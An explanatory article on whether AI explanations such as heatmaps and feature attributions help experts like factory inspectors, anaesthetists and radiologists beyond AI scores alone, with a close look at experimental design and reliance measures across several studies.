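# Do AI explanations help experts do their jobs better than AI scores alone?

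## What must be compared to measure the effect of an explanation

Many AI tools give experts a score, such as how likely an X-ray is to show a lesion, how risky a payment looks, or whether a product has a fault. Some tools also explain the score, and research on how to produce these explanations is called explainable AI. A common argument for explanations is that an expert who can see why the AI produced a score should be better at telling good advice from bad. Researchers have tested this argument on doctors, factory workers and fraud analysts, with conflicting results, partly because their experiments compared different things.

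Suppose an inspector in an electronics factory has to approve or reject circuit boards from photographs. An AI scores each board from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). The inspector knows that a score below 90 suggests a defect, and that the AI is sometimes wrong. If the screen shows only a score of 62, the inspector can search the whole board, trust the score or ignore it. If the screen shows the same score and a red patch over one corner of the photograph, the inspector can go straight to that corner and see whether a component is missing or the patch covers a speck of dust. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at a Siemens factory with essentially these two screens.

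### What the expert sees

The screen with only the 62 is an example of black-box AI, which shows the user a score or prediction without a reason for it. The screen with the red patch is an example of explainable AI, which shows the same kind of score with an explanation. Both screens can use the same model. Senoner and colleagues stress that their explanation added no information from the AI's side, because the score was identical. The explanation gave workers something they could check against their own knowledge of the product.

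Most experiments with experts use either heatmaps or feature attributions. A heatmap is a coloured overlay marking the parts of an image that most affected the AI's score, like the red patch on the circuit board. A feature attribution lists the input factors that raised or lowered a score, and by how much. For example, a fraud analyst might see that a mismatch between billing and delivery address raised a payment's risk score by 40 points, while the age of the customer's account lowered it by 15.

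LIME and SHAP are two popular methods for producing such lists. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested both with fraud analysts. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case and records the AI's score for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum that roughly reproduces those scores for cases close to the original, and the weights serve as the explanation.

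SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players, treating the factors as the players and the score as the winnings. It calculates how much adding each factor changes the score, averaged over all possible orders of adding the factors. These average changes add up to the difference between this case's score and the average score.

Neither method guarantees a good explanation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how studies measure people's use of AI advice, notes that a prediction can be right while its explanation is wrong, and vice versa.

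### Which groups to compare

Researchers call each condition in an experiment an arm. An experiment on explanations can have up to five:

- the expert working with no AI, known as the unaided baseline
- the AI working with no expert
- the expert with a score
- the expert with a score and an explanation
- the expert with a score and a placebo explanation, which is random or irrelevant

Each pair of arms answers a different question.

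| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Expert alone and AI alone | Which is more accurate without the other? |
| Expert alone and expert with score | Does the score help? |
| Expert alone and expert with score and explanation | Does the whole tool help? |
| AI alone and expert with either kind of aid | Does the expert improve on the AI? |
| Expert with score and expert with score and explanation | Does the explanation help? |
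| Expert with score and expert with score and placebo | Does the mere presence of an explanation change decisions? |
| Expert with score and explanation and expert with score and placebo | Does the content of the explanation matter? |

The explanation effect is the difference in performance between experts who get a score with an explanation and experts who get the same score alone. Comparing explained AI with an unaided baseline can't measure it, because the expert gains a score and an explanation at once:

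gain from the whole tool = gain from the score + explanation effect

Suppose unaided inspectors judge 80% of boards correctly, inspectors with a score 88%, and inspectors with a score and a heatmap 86%. An experiment without the score-only arm would show a gain of 6 percentage points for explainable AI, even though adding the heatmap lowered accuracy by 2 points. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) makes this objection to a study of anaesthetists that compared explained AI with no AI. Such a study may still help a hospital decide whether to buy a complete tool, but not whether to pay extra for the explanations.

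Experts in both arms must see the same scores and cases and have the same time limit. If the arm with explanations used a better model, the difference in results would reflect both the model and the explanations. When researchers compare several explanation methods, the displays should also look alike, as Jesus and colleagues recommend, so that no method does better because of its graphics.

A placebo arm, in which people see nonsense explanations, can reveal whether an explanation's content matters. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a review of AI-advised decisions, reports that the mere presence of an explanation can raise people's trust in AI advice, in some experiments regardless of the explanation's quality. One hypothesis is that people don't really engage with what the explanation shows. If so, a nonsense explanation should work about as well as a real one. To test this, Amarasinghe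 and colleagues included both random and irrelevant explanations in their study of fraud analysts.

A study with a placebo arm still needs a score-only arm, because a placebo explanation can make people perform worse. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), an experiment with 1,150 online workers, people who saw uninformative explanations were worse at predicting an AI's decisions than people who saw none. A real explanation could do better than such a placebo and still be no better than the score alone.

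### Where a gain in accuracy comes from

Even the right comparison yields only one number, and very different behaviour can lie behind it. For yes/no decisions, simple accounting separates the parts. A decision is correct in just two situations: the AI was right and the expert followed it, or the AI was wrong and the expert overruled it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, build their analysis on this fact. In terms of rates, it becomes:

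accuracy = q·f + (1 − q)·o

Here q is the AI's accuracy, f is the share of correct advice that the expert follows, and o is the share of wrong advice that the expert overrules. If the AI gives a score such as 62, a cutoff must turn it into advice before f and o can be counted. The formula works only for yes/no decisions, where an expert who overrules a wrong "defective" always ends up with "faultless", which is correct. But a doctor who overrules a wrong diagnosis can easily pick another wrong one.

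Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong, which happens at a rate of 1 − o, and underreliance is overruling the AI when it is right, which happens at a rate of 1 − f.

Now take an invented case of 1,000 boards and an AI that is right about 900 of them (q = 0.9).

| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed, out of 900 | 765 (f = 0.85) | 855 (f = 0.95) |
| Wrong advice overruled, out of 100 | 60 (o = 0.60) | 40 (o = 0.40) |
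| Correct decisions, out of 1,000 | 825 | 895 |

The heatmap raises the inspectors' accuracy from 82.5% to 89.5%, even though they accept 60 of the AI's 100 errors instead of 40. They also become worse at telling good advice from bad. With the score alone, they follow 85% of the correct advice and 40% of the wrong advice, a gap of 45 points. With the heatmap, they follow 95% of the correct advice and 60% of the wrong advice, a gap of 35 points. The factory would do slightly better using the AI alone, which is 90% accurate.

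The gain depends on the AI being right so often. At q = 0.9, the AI gives nine correct pieces of advice for every wrong one, so one extra point of f makes up for nine lost points of o. If the AI were right only 60% of the time, the same change in behaviour would make the heatmap lower accuracy by 2 points. At two-thirds, the heatmap would leave accuracy unchanged. Researchers often set q by choosing which cases go into a study, so they can change the size or even the sign of the explanation's effect without changing the explanation.

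Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) report a result close to the invented case in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 623 laypeople to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles, and gave each person AI advice that was right 10 times and wrong twice. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation written by a language model. When the AI was right, its advice raised accuracy by 8.6 points without the explanation and 13.4 points with it. When the AI was wrong, its advice lowered accuracy by 14.6 points without the explanation and 21.1 points with it. Averaged over all 12 answers, accuracy improved by about 3 points more with the explanation than without it. If people had behaved the same way with an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time, adding the explanation would have lowered their overall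 accuracy.

An explanation can raise accuracy without helping anyone spot errors. If inspectors can't tell right advice from wrong and blindly follow half the advice of an AI that is 90% accurate, their accuracy will be 50%. If an explanation leads them to blindly follow 80% of it, their accuracy will rise to 74%. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that such people can't beat the AI on average, but that their accuracy improves with any increase in agreement until it matches the AI's. The overall rate of agreement doesn't show whether people spot errors either. In one of their examples, the AI is right in 7 of 10 cases and the person follows it in 7 of 10. Final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which 7 the person follows.

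This is why it is useful to report f and o separately. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, with no measurable drop in how often they overruled wrong advice. However, the effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between correct and wrong advice, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed the AI more when it came with explanations, largely in cases where it was wrong, and their accuracy hardly changed.

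An inspector who would have rejected the board anyway counts as having "followed" the AI, even though the advice changed nothing. Many researchers therefore ask for a decision before showing the advice, then let the person revise it. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a procedure of this kind. It shows who changed their mind and in which direction. But in many real jobs the score is on the screen from the start, and people who have already given an answer may cling to it.

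### Accuracy when faults are rare

Ordinary accuracy misleads when one answer is much more common than the other. The Siemens test set had 172 faultless boards and 28 defective ones, so an inspector who approved everything would be right 86% of the time and find no defects at all. Senoner and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positive cases judged correctly and the share of negative cases judged correctly:

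balanced accuracy = ½ × (correct positives ÷ all positives + correct negatives ÷ all negatives)

An inspector who approves every board gets 100% of the faultless boards right and 0% of the defective ones, for a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing. In this set, each missed defect lowers balanced accuracy by about 1.8 points, and each wrongly rejected board lowers it by about 0.3. These weights come from the number of boards of each kind and may not match what the two errors cost the factory.

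The formula with q, f and o still works here, but researchers have to apply it to defective and faultless boards separately and then average the two results. Separating them matters if, for example, a heatmap helps people confirm defects but does little to reassure them about faultless boards.

### Different experts in each arm, or the same ones

In a between-subject design, each expert works in only one arm. Senoner and colleagues randomly assigned workers to see either the AI score alone or the score with a heatmap. Nobody in the score-only arm had practised with heatmaps, so nothing could carry over. But experts differ a great deal in skill. With few people per arm, chance can put more of the better ones in one arm, and having each person judge hundreds of cases doesn't solve this.

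In a within-subject design, each expert works in several arms and is compared with themselves, so differences in skill between experts matter much less. This is a big advantage when few experts are available, but the order of the arms can affect the results. Jesus and colleagues gave fraud analysts transaction data alone, then data with a score, then data with a score and an explanation. Because information was added in that order, its effect is hard to separate from the effects of practice and fatigue. Researchers can reduce this problem by varying the order and using new cases in each stage, but experts may still remember what earlier explanations taught them to look for.

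Some experiments combine the two designs. Xu and colleagues gave each participant only one type of explanation, but had everyone judge each image twice, once with the AI and once without. They could therefore measure the effect of the AI by comparing each person's judgments, but had to compare different people to measure the effect of the explanation.

### Why the participants should be experts

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed three levels of evaluation that the field still uses. At the time, researchers mostly judged explanation methods by whether they seemed reasonable.

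Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation method on the real task, with real data and the people who do that task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allow a shorter or partial version of the task, to make experts easier to recruit. Human-grounded evaluation uses people, often laypeople, on a simplified task. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, or predict the AI's answer from an input and an explanation. Functionally-grounded evaluation scores explanations without human participants, using a formal measure that stands in for quality, such as how few factors an explanation contains.

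The lower levels of testing are also useful. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend human-grounded tests for general questions, such as which explanations people understand best under time pressure, and want results at each level to inform the others. Testing at the top level does not guarantee a sound experiment, however. The anaesthetist study that Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise used real doctors and historical data from real surgeries, but it had no score-only arm.

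Most of the evidence comes from studies of laypeople. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used laypeople or crowd workers, who do short online tasks for small payments. In *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of heatmap studies, at least 61.8% of the studies used laypeople and 8.8% used domain experts, people who do the tested task, or one very close to it, as a job. The images in 69.1% of the studies were easy for laypeople to classify.

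There are good reasons to doubt that such results carry over. The main one is that explanations are supposed to work by drawing on what the user already knows. The red patch helps an inspector who knows what belongs in that corner of the board, while someone who doesn't know can only decide whether the patch looks convincing. Crowd workers also often want to finish quickly for the money, so they may spend less time with a system than its real users would (*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, 2025). And the simplified tasks may measure the wrong skill, such as predicting an AI's output, which hardly any job consists of. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's success at such predictions did not show whether the explanations would help them make decisions.

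Few studies compare experts and laypeople directly, and their results are mixed. Xu and colleagues tested 153 primary care physicians as well as laypeople. Written explanations made the laypeople follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Wrong advice affected the physicians much less, and explanations did not help them more than the prediction alone. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the bare prediction and 17.7 with the written explanation, a difference that Digital Health Insights, a trade outlet, reports as not statistically significant. Still, both groups did worse with wrong advice when they saw it before making their own judgment. Expertise may not explain the whole difference between the groups, because laypeople chose between two answers while physicians typed in their top three diagnoses.

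When Senoner and colleagues repeated their factory task with online workers, however, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, close to the 7.7 points among factory staff. Spotting a missing component by comparing a board with a photograph of a perfect one may need less training than recognising a skin disease. Results from lay people probably apply better to experts when the task depends less on specialist knowledge, but two experiments are weak evidence for a general rule.

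Experts are hard to recruit, which helps explain why so few studies use them. Many specialists declined to take part in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a sleep medicine study, mainly because they feared that AI would replace them or that their expert knowledge would become public. Having few participants limits how many groups a study can compare. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) includes one study of experts diagnosing skin disease and another of laypeople playing blackjack. The lay study had eight groups, including some that got no explanations, while the expert study had only two groups, both of which got explanations.

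## Anaesthetists, lung specialists and telehealth clinicians: explained AI compared with no AI

Several studies that appear to show the value of explainable AI in medicine compared it only with no AI. The gains were often large, but because no clinicians were shown the AI's score alone, all of the gains could have come from the predictions rather than the explanations.

### Anaesthetists who did worse than the score on their screen

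Patients under general anaesthesia can run short of oxygen, which can harm the heart and brain. Monitors track blood oxygen continuously but show a drop only once it has begun. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) describes Prescience, a system built from records of 53,126 procedures at two hospitals to warn anaesthetists earlier. Before an operation, Prescience estimates the risk that the patient's blood oxygen saturation will fall to 92% or lower at any point. During the operation, it estimates this risk for the next five minutes.

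Prescience shows the risk as a multiple of the usual odds, along with the factors behind it. In one example, the odds are 2.4 times the usual. High body mass index multiplies them by 1.9, shallow breaths by 1.4 and smaller factors by 1.2, while a normal pulse multiplies them by 0.75. Prescience calculates these figures using the same game-theory rule as SHAP. SHAP's contributions are normally added together, but Prescience works with the logarithm of the odds. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the odds, so 1.9 × 1.4 × 1.2 × 0.75 gives about 2.4.

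Five practising anaesthetists tested Prescience on recorded data from past operations. They estimated the risk in 198 cases before surgery and at 523 moments during surgery. The researchers split the cases into two sets. Three anaesthetists used Prescience for the first set only, and the other two used it for the second set only, so each worked both with and without help but never judged the same case twice.

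The study measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen case in which oxygen fell gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen case in which it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with score and explanation | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a drop at any time in the operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
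| Predict a drop in the next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Both gains were statistically significant. But Lundberg and colleagues tested significance by resampling the cases, not the doctors, so the result is weak evidence of how much other anaesthetists would gain. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise the study for having no score-only arm, but still call it compelling evidence that the system as a whole could improve decisions.

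The last column shows that the score alone could account for the whole gain. An anaesthetist who ignored the explanation and copied the score would have reached 0.83 on the first task and 0.81 on the second. With both the score and the explanation, the doctors closed only about 70% of the gap between their unaided performance and the AI's on the first task, and 80% on the second. When they departed from Prescience's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. The data are consistent with a score-only group reaching 0.70 on the first task, which would mean the explanation added 0.06, or reaching 0.80, which would mean it did harm.

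*Intraoperative prediction of postanaesthesia care unit hypotension* (Palla, Hyland and colleagues, 2021) also did not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the score. Nine anaesthetists each estimated the chance of low blood pressure in the recovery room for 192 patients. They then saw the model's risk score together with the five factors that contributed most to it, and estimated again. Their AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.74, while the model alone reached 0.82. Showing the score first, asking for another estimate and only then revealing the factors would have given at least a rough measure of what the factors added.

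A University of Washington news release on Prescience nevertheless stressed the explanations, quoting senior author Su-In Lee as saying that the method "opens this black box". The release also said that Prescience could help anaesthetists anticipate and prevent 2.4 million more cases of low blood oxygen a year in the United States. The paper's estimate is only for anticipating cases, not preventing them, and it assumes that doctors now anticipate 15% of cases.

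An explanation might matter most for prevention. A doctor who sees only "2.4" has to look for the cause, but if the explanation shows that shallow breaths are raising the risk, they can consider adjusting the ventilator. Lundberg and colleagues estimate that 20% of Prescience's risk prediction is based on drugs and settings that the anaesthetist controls. But doctors in their experiment only made predictions, so it would have missed this benefit even if one group had seen the score alone.

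### Lung specialists who beat the AI

Copying the AI can't explain every case where experts do better with explained AI than with no AI. *Collaboration between explainable artificial intelligence and pulmonologists improves the accuracy* (Das, Happaerts and colleagues, 2023) found that lung specialists with explained AI did better than both the specialists alone and the AI alone.

The specialists read reports of lung function tests, which measure things like how much air the lungs hold and how fast a patient can blow it out. Each report came with brief notes on smoking and symptoms. They chose from eight options, including "healthy", and gave a first choice and up to three alternatives.

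The AI suggested the most probable diagnosis, plus a second if it estimated that one's probability at above 15%. For a 34-year-old smoker who was short of breath, it suggested COPD (a chronic lung disease often linked to smoking) at 38.5% and a group of other obstructive diseases at 21.7%. A bar chart beside each suggestion showed the five inputs that affected it most, such as age and smoking history, with green bars for evidence in favour and red for evidence against.

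Sixteen specialists from one Belgian hospital group took part in the first phase and 62 from across Europe in the second. Each phase used a different set of 24 patients. With the explained AI, the share of correct first choices rose from 65.1% to 75.5% in the first phase and from 69.3% to 74.6% in the second. The AI alone got 62.5% right in both phases. It had reached 74% in earlier testing, but the researchers swapped in some cases it got wrong to see how doctors would respond to bad advice.

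The doctors beat the AI by 12 or 13 points, so they must have been selective about its advice. They could have done this with the suggestions alone, without the bar charts. The correct diagnosis was among the AI's one or two suggestions for 22 of the 24 patients in the first phase and 21 in the second. A doctor who hadn't thought of COPD could see it suggested and check it against the report. The doctors were also less confident at the start in the cases where they later changed their answers, and they could tell which cases they were unsure about without a chart.

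The study therefore has no arm in which doctors saw the suggestions and probabilities without the charts. It also has none in which they read the reports twice without AI. Every doctor read each report alone and then again with the AI, so the second reading may account for some of the gain. Das and colleagues accept that a learning effect is possible, but point out that the changed answers always included at least one of the AI's suggestions. The doctors listed nearly three of the eight options per patient on average, so many of their answers would have overlapped with the AI's anyway, which weakens this evidence.

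The doctors' accuracy fell slightly when the AI's first suggestion was wrong and rose much more when it was right. They also reported agreeing less with wrong suggestions. Das and colleagues take this as a sign that overreliance was limited, and think that explanations may help prevent it. But they say that only a controlled study with and without explanations could settle whether explanations have this effect.

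### Telehealth clinicians compared with a scoring rule

Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) mainly compared explained AI with the Modified Centor Score, a simple rule that estimates the chance of strep throat from the patient's age, fever, cough, swollen neck glands and the state of the tonsils. The title of their paper, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, still credits explanations with the improvement in accuracy.

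The participants were 121 physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who treat patients remotely in the United States. For each patient, they read a short description, looked at a smartphone photo of the throat and predicted whether the patient had strep. Everyone judged four patients with the Centor score and then four different patients with an AI that said "positive" or "negative". The researchers randomly assigned each clinician to one of three versions of the AI:

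- The first showed general performance figures for the AI, such as how many strep cases it detects, next to the same figures for a rapid strep test.
- The second showed a feature attribution for four visible signs, such as pus and enlarged tonsils.
- The third showed two similar throats with the same diagnosis and two throats with the opposite one.

Gomez and colleagues count all three versions as explainable AI. But the performance figures in the first version show clinicians how often the AI is right in general, not why it called a particular throat positive. This version is therefore closer to black-box AI, and the paper acknowledges that users might still see it that way. Including it makes the study more informative than its main comparison suggests.

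| What clinicians saw | Strep cases identified | Strep-free cases identified | All cases correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centor score | 10% | 75% | 42% |
| AI with performance figures | 62% | 77% | 69% |
| AI with feature attribution | 60% | 65% | 63% |
| AI with example images | 62% | 90% | 76% |

The share of strep cases that clinicians identified rose by about 50 percentage points with the AI, and it rose just as much for the group that got no explanation of individual predictions. The example images seem to have helped more with strep-free cases, but the only significant difference between the AI groups on those cases was between example images and feature attribution. Overall accuracy was 6 points lower with feature attribution and 7 points higher with example images than with performance figures, but neither difference was statistically significant. With about 40 clinicians per group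 and four patients each, the study can't rule out effects of that size.

Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of explanations, because the performance figures may have changed how much people trusted the AI. A fourth group that saw only "positive" or "negative" would have solved this problem.

The large gain over the Centor score may not have come from better information, either. The score gave patients with strep a likelihood of only 11–17%, and those without it 5–10%. A clinician who takes 17% at face value will predict that the patient doesn't have strep, whereas the AI gave a plain verdict. The Centor cases also came first and involved different patients, so practice and case difficulty may have affected the result.

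The researchers used a mock-up AI and made all its answers correct, so anyone who followed it more often was bound to score better. The study therefore couldn't test whether explanations help clinicians catch an AI's mistakes.

### The case for comparing with no AI

The comparison with no AI is the one that matters to a hospital deciding whether to buy a complete tool. If the explanations cost nothing extra, the hospital may not care whether any benefit comes from them or from the scores.

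*Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement* (Fritz, King and colleagues, 2022) is the plan for a trial at a hospital in St. Louis. Clinicians remotely monitoring live operations rated each patient's risk of death and kidney injury in the period after surgery. For a randomly chosen half of the reviews, they could consult an AI's predicted probabilities and a list of the main factors with their Shapley values. Fritz, King and colleagues chose a control group without AI because it "mimics current practice more closely" than giving that group another aid.

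*Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024) reports a trial with 5,071 patients and 89 clinicians. Clinicians' AUC for predicting death was 0.780 without the AI and 0.793 with it. For kidney injury, it was 0.688 without and 0.734 with. Neither difference was statistically significant, although only 98 patients died, so the result for death is very uncertain. The models had reached an AUC of about 0.9 for both outcomes on earlier patients, and clinicians who saw the predictions agreed with them more. The studies with recorded operations might have suggested a bigger improvement, so the comparison with current practice was worth making. But the trial had no score-only arm, so it can't show whether the explanations helped, hindered or made no difference.

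A shortage of experts is another reason to keep the design simple. Lundberg and colleagues had five anaesthetists and 198 cases for their first task. Adding a third arm would have left each doctor with about 66 cases per arm instead of 99, making the estimate of the tool's overall effect less precise.

The most interesting defence is that doctors may not use a bare score. Lundberg and colleagues argue that physicians find it hard to trust predictions without explanations. If so, an experiment that shows every participant a bare score would overstate how much the score would help in a real hospital, where doctors can ignore it. Explanations could then be valuable because they get doctors to use the tool, even if they provide no further benefit.

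The strep throat study offers little support for this idea. On a 7-point scale, clinicians rated their trust at 4.65 with performance figures, 4.62 with feature attribution and 4.82 with example images, and the differences were not significant. The idea could still be right, because ratings in an online survey don't reliably show what doctors would do at work. But some experts do use predictions that come without reasons. Dermatologists diagnosing melanoma, for example, have become more accurate with AI that gave no explanation.

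## Physicians reading chest X-rays with explanations that no AI produced

In one chest X-ray experiment, researchers gave physicians the same advice with and without an explanation, a comparison missing from the medical studies above. A senior radiologist, rather than an AI, wrote the advice and drew the explanations, but the researchers told about half of the physicians that an AI had produced them.

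### Arrows that always pointed to the right place

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) tested 106 radiologists and 117 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine. The non-radiologists often read chest X-rays, for example on night shifts when no radiologist is available, but have had little formal training in reading them.

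Each participant reviewed eight patients online. For each patient, they saw a short history, the X-ray and the advice, which was written findings and a diagnosis. In four randomly chosen cases, arrows on the X-ray also pointed to the area the diagnosis was based on. The physicians could agree with the diagnosis, agree with a slight change, or disagree and give their own. Some read that all the advice came from "CHEST-AI", and the others read that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson.

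The researchers had to drop two of the cases, one because it showed a normal chest with nothing to point at, and the other because a technical fault left out the arrows. Across the remaining six, arrows raised the accuracy of the internal and emergency physicians by 5.7 percentage points (p = 0.042), or about one more correct answer for every 18 X-rays. Radiologists improved by 3.4 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.120).

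All the advice was correct, as in the strep throat study, so "accuracy" here is just how often physicians agreed with the advice. Arrows could have raised accuracy simply by making the diagnosis more persuasive.

This is a realistic possibility, because physicians often accept wrong advice too. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) used the same eight cases without arrows and gave each physician two wrong diagnoses as advice. 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians were wrong both times the advice was wrong. For the 2023 experiment, the researchers chose to test an ideal adviser. They also worried that participants would dismiss the adviser if it made errors among only eight cases.

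Even the version without arrows gave physicians a reason for the diagnosis, because its written findings described what was visible on the X-ray. The experiment therefore measured what arrows add to a written reason, and they might add more to a score alone.

The averages also mix advice labelled as human with advice labelled as AI. In Gaube and colleagues' regression, arrows multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.3 when the advice was attributed to the radiologist, but only by about 1.3 when it was attributed to the AI. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.139). Still, the smaller figure is the one relevant to AI explanations, and the headline result of 5.7 points doesn't show it.

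### Did the radiologists gain nothing?

Arrows may help radiologists as much as they help internal and emergency physicians. Working back from the p-values gives a 95% confidence interval for the gain of roughly 0 to 11 points for the internal and emergency physicians, and roughly −1 to 8 points for the radiologists. A true gain of 5 points in both groups would fit these results well.

To show that the groups differ, researchers have to test the difference between the two gains, which is only 2.3 points. By a rough calculation, the standard error of that difference is 3.5 points, so chance alone could easily produce it. The published regression includes no term for whether the effect of the arrows depends on expertise. The study also had fewer physicians than the 128 per group that Gaube and colleagues had wanted.

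The radiologists also had less room to improve. With arrows and the AI label, they accepted 94.6% of the correct diagnoses, compared with 86.8% for the other physicians. On the hardest case, arrows seem to have helped radiologists substantially too. Gaube and colleagues suggest that high scores on the easier cases may have hidden a benefit.

They also suggest that radiologists didn't need the arrows, because the written findings were enough to direct their attention. A study of real AI gives this some support. *Impact of Different Artificial Intelligence User Interfaces* (Tang, Lai and colleagues, 2023) found that a commercial tool's text output alone improved radiologists' detection of lung nodules and masses compared with no AI.

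If this is right, a mark may most help people who can recognise a finding once they see it but have trouble locating it. An emergency physician may know what a small collapsed area of lung looks like and still miss the faint line that shows it. A radiologist who reads the same diagnosis already knows where to look, and a layperson might not recognise the line even with an arrow on it. This account is plausible, but six X-rays are far too few to establish it.

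### Boxes compared with example X-rays

Another test of expert-made explanations, run in 2022, used the same eight cases, but the advice was wrong for two of them. The participants were 132 radiologists and 88 internal or emergency physicians in the United States, three-quarters of them still in residency. They studied each X-ray and then saw a diagnosis from a fictional AI. Radiologists had written the advice, and the confidence shown with it was a random number between 65% and 94%.

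Three radiologists made the explanations. Some participants saw labelled boxes around the areas that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition, with a note that the AI had found the patient's image similar to it.

| | Boxes | Example X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with correct advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
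| Time spent on correct advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

When the advice was correct, physicians were significantly more accurate with boxes than with examples. The difference was largest for findings that are easy to miss. For a broken rib, 64% of physicians with boxes gave the right diagnosis, compared with 46% of those with an example, which showed somebody else's broken rib and not which of this patient's ribs to check. For a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, the figures were 97% and 80%.

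When the advice was wrong, about three in four answers were wrong in both groups. The 2.5-point difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but it was based on only 429 answers. Even if we treat each answer as independent, the data are compatible with anything from boxes lowering accuracy by about 11 points to boxes raising it by about 6, so they don't show that boxes are harmless when the AI is wrong.

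The researchers also combined agreement and speed into a measure of how quickly physicians accepted the advice. Physicians shown boxes scored higher on it whether the advice was right or wrong. This suggests that the boxes helped with correct advice partly because physicians checked it less before accepting it, which would be a problem with an AI that is wrong more often.

No physician in this experiment got the diagnosis without an explanation, so the experiment can't measure the effect of adding one. Physicians were more accurate and faster with boxes than with example X-rays, but boxes may have been no better than the diagnosis alone.

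The experiment also doesn't settle who benefits. When the advice was correct, non-radiologists did better with boxes than with examples only if the AI's stated confidence was high, and radiologists did so only if it was low. But the researchers had deliberately drawn looser boxes and chosen less typical examples for low-confidence advice. The radiologists may therefore have done better with boxes because the poor examples helped them little, rather than because the boxes helped them a lot.

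### Why researchers play the AI themselves

This method is known as "Wizard of Oz", after the story's wizard, who is really a man behind a curtain. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments on AI advice, explains that the method saves the work of building a system and gives researchers more control over how the AI behaves and what its explanations look like.

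Control over the advice is valuable because a real model's errors don't occur at random. The model may be right mostly on easy X-rays, which may also get the clearest heatmaps. Physicians may then do well when the heatmap is clear even if it didn't help them. Researchers who write the advice themselves can show some physicians a right diagnosis and others a wrong one for the same X-ray. They can also keep the quality of the explanations constant, or vary it on purpose.

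Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, gave radiologists the same advice with and without a mark on the image. The radiologists read 90 chest X-rays, half of them showing lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart. They had no AI in the first session. In the other three, a sham AI called each image "normal" or "abnormal" and was wrong about the same 12 images each time. In the last session only, a box marked the suspicious area on every image the AI called abnormal. Without the box, radiologists saw only the AI's label, so the study isolates the effect of the box, at least in principle.

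The sham AI labeled four of the cancers normal. Radiologists missed these cancers 33.0% of the time without boxes and 20.7% of the time in the session with boxes (p = 0.04). With no AI, they had missed them 2.7% of the time. When the AI labeled a healthy chest abnormal, radiologists wrongly ordered a follow-up scan 86.0% of the time without boxes and 80.5% with them, which was not a significant difference.

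The first result is odd because the four missed cancers had no box in either session. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved effort, leaving radiologists more attention for the supposedly normal ones. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists had already read the same X-rays three times. The analysis also covers only five radiologists, so across the four images the whole difference is two or three readings. Both problems weaken the evidence, even though the researchers controlled the advice.

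### From drawn marks to real heatmaps

Simulating explanations gives researchers this control, but *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* warns that these may differ from the explanations real methods produce. Senoner and colleagues list the lack of real explainable AI as a limitation of earlier research with experts.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026), heatmaps from two AI models located findings on chest X-rays much less accurately than radiologists did. The heatmaps were checked against 520 findings that radiologists had outlined. The hottest point fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with the better model and 38.1% with the other. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, hit the outline 88.8% of the time.

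Even some of the hits may depend little on the patient's image. An enlarged heart, for example, is always in roughly the same place, so a mark always placed there would often be right. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) tested this by comparing marks with control marks that differed only in position. Radiologists' marks did better than these controls, but the models' marks did not.

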